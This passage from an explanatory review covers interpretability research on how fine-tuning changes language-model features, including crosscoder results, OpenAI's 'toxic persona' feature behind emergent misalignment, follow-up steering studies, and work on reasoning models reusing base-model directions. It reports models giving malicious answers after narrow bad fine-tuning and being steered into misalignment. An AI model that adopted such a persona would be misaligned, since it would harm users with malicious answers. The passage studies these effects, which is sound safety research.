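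Minder and colleagues also tested whether Δ, the relative difference between a feature's two decoder lengths, identifies the features that matter. They split the 3,176 features with the highest Δ in the BatchTopK crosscoder into an upper and a lower half. On the early tokens, the upper half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, Δ failed to identify the important features because of the sparsity artefacts, but ranking by latent scaling worked nearly as well as Δ did with BatchTopK.

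The dictionary still misses a lot. Combining the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the full-response gap than using all the features did. Copying the chat model's activations only at the markers between conversation turns did at least as well as using the upper half of the features. It is therefore possible to get about as far in making the base model's activations work like the chat model's without a dictionary.

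The 59% refers to a gap that includes only what chat training changed in the first half of the network, because every hybrid uses the chat model's later layers. If training had changed only how later layers respond to an old feature, the two models' vectors at the middle layer would be identical and there would be no gap.

Closing the gap doesn't show that the features are new either. A crosscoder has only one activation per feature for both models, so an old direction that the chat model uses in new contexts could close the gap just as well as a new direction.

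### Persona features in the original model

OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment makes the reverse test, by adding features to the old model and leaving its weights alone. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad material, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on several such datasets and compared it before and after:

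1. They ran both versions on 44 test prompts and read the activations with one fixed SAE of 2.1 million features.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model and narrowed the list to the ten that produced the most misalignment. They also subtracted these ten from the fine-tuned models.
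4. They examined the texts that activate each of the ten most strongly.

To compare features fairly, they used for each one the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.

The most effective feature ranked tenth by increase in activation. It responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role, so the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning amplified them, because a model playing such a character is more likely to produce the bad training examples.

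Ranking features by activation can find an old feature that has become more active, which a comparison of decoder directions misses. It may also give early warning of misalignment. The toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. The ranking did not depend on having the right test prompts, since the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100 when the researchers used only the fine-tuning data.

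However, this procedure is bound to favour old features. OpenAI trained the SAE on pretraining text, so it probably has no feature for a concept that first appeared in fine-tuning. The steering step then keeps only features that work in the original model, which excludes any feature whose effect depends on changes to later layers. MMDiff has the opposite bias, because it selects features by their effect in the new model. Wang and colleagues also note that their fine-tuning was brief and longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

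The steering result is still convincing. Steering the original GPT-4o with this direction produced misaligned answers without changing its weights, so its later layers must already have linked the direction to such answers.

Two later studies support this account in open models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found such features in four models. Steering aligned models with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction brought them almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text related to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the features came from such documents, but only retraining a model without those documents could prove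 it.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) takes its directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning, which avoids the problem of directions that fit only the later model. Nadaf ran the same responses through the model twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. The differences in activation gave a small subspace for each of four topics, and these subspaces overlapped far more than chance would predict.

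Adding this structure to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect. In a separate experiment, Nadaf projected the subspace out throughout fine-tuning, and the misalignment rate was 0%, compared with 27.7% without the projection. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size made no difference.

The projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have prevented misalignment by blocking that learning, not just the spread of the behaviour to other topics. Nadaf also started from an instruction-tuned model, so the structure could have formed during instruction tuning rather than pretraining.

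### Creating a feature or changing its use

If the old model already responds to a direction, training may have changed when the model uses it. To tell this apart from other changes, researchers need to know how active the direction was in the old model as well as what happens when they add it:

| Active in the old model on the test inputs? | Does adding it produce the behaviour in the old model? | What training probably changed |
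|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Yes | When the model uses the feature |
| Often | No | How later layers respond to it |
| Often | Yes | Little, or only the feature's strength |
| Rarely | No | Possibly both, so the feature may be new |

A "no" in the second column is weaker evidence than a "yes", because the direction may fit the old model badly or the researchers may have added too little of it.

The persona features belong in the first row. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of the second. It studies backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, and compares Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made from it. The researchers ran both models on the same reasoning texts and calculated a difference in means for each at layer 10, using tokens shortly before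 the backtracking.

The base model's direction and the reasoning model's direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one made the reasoning model backtrack more, as measured by how often it wrote "wait" or "hmm". The base model's direction worked about as well as the reasoning model's. Neither direction had this effect in the base model. The base model already had the representation, but only the reasoning model used it to start backtracking. This direction would look new by MMDiff's standard, which is a large effect in the new model and none in the old.

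Ward and colleagues don't claim that the direction fully explains backtracking. The direction is active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and sometimes inactive where the model does. They studied only one pair of models, and even random noise made the reasoning model write "wait" somewhat more often.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They used small SAEs to sort a reasoning model's sentences into between 5 and 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they trained a steering vector for the base model. The base model then wrote the answer, but wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's SAE chose which vector to add. Their measure is the share of the accuracy gap that this hybrid recovers:

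recovery = (A_hybrid − A_base) / (A_reasoning − A_base)

The result depended on how the reasoning model had been trained. With a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, the base model scored 69.5% on the mathematics test GSM8K, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap between the other two. With a reasoning model of the same size trained to imitate another model's reasoning, the scores were 69.4%, 78.4% and 97.6%, and the hybrid recovered only 32% of the gap.

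Average recovery across three mathematics tests was about 76% for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper reports an average of 11% for the four that learned by imitation, although the twelve results in its table average 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation also changes the abilities.

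In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, choosing the kind of step at random reduced recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model worse, so both the vectors and their timing matter. But the researchers trained these vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next token, so their success is weaker evidence that the base model already had the ability than a direction found in its own activity would be. The paper also acknowledges that the low recovery after imitation training could mean that the vectors were not trained successfully.

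Visual instruction tuning also trains a model to imitate given answers, so the results for reinforcement learning may not carry over to vision-language models. The evidence for the spatial features is still incomplete, because the Oxford group removed the ten directions from both checkpoints but reports steering only for the base version. Adding a single direction there raised accuracy by 2.6 points on average, which hints that the later layers could already respond to some of the directions before instruction tuning. If the group also steered mix-448, added random directions to both versions and recorded how active each feature is in each version on the same images, it could place every feature in one of the four rows.
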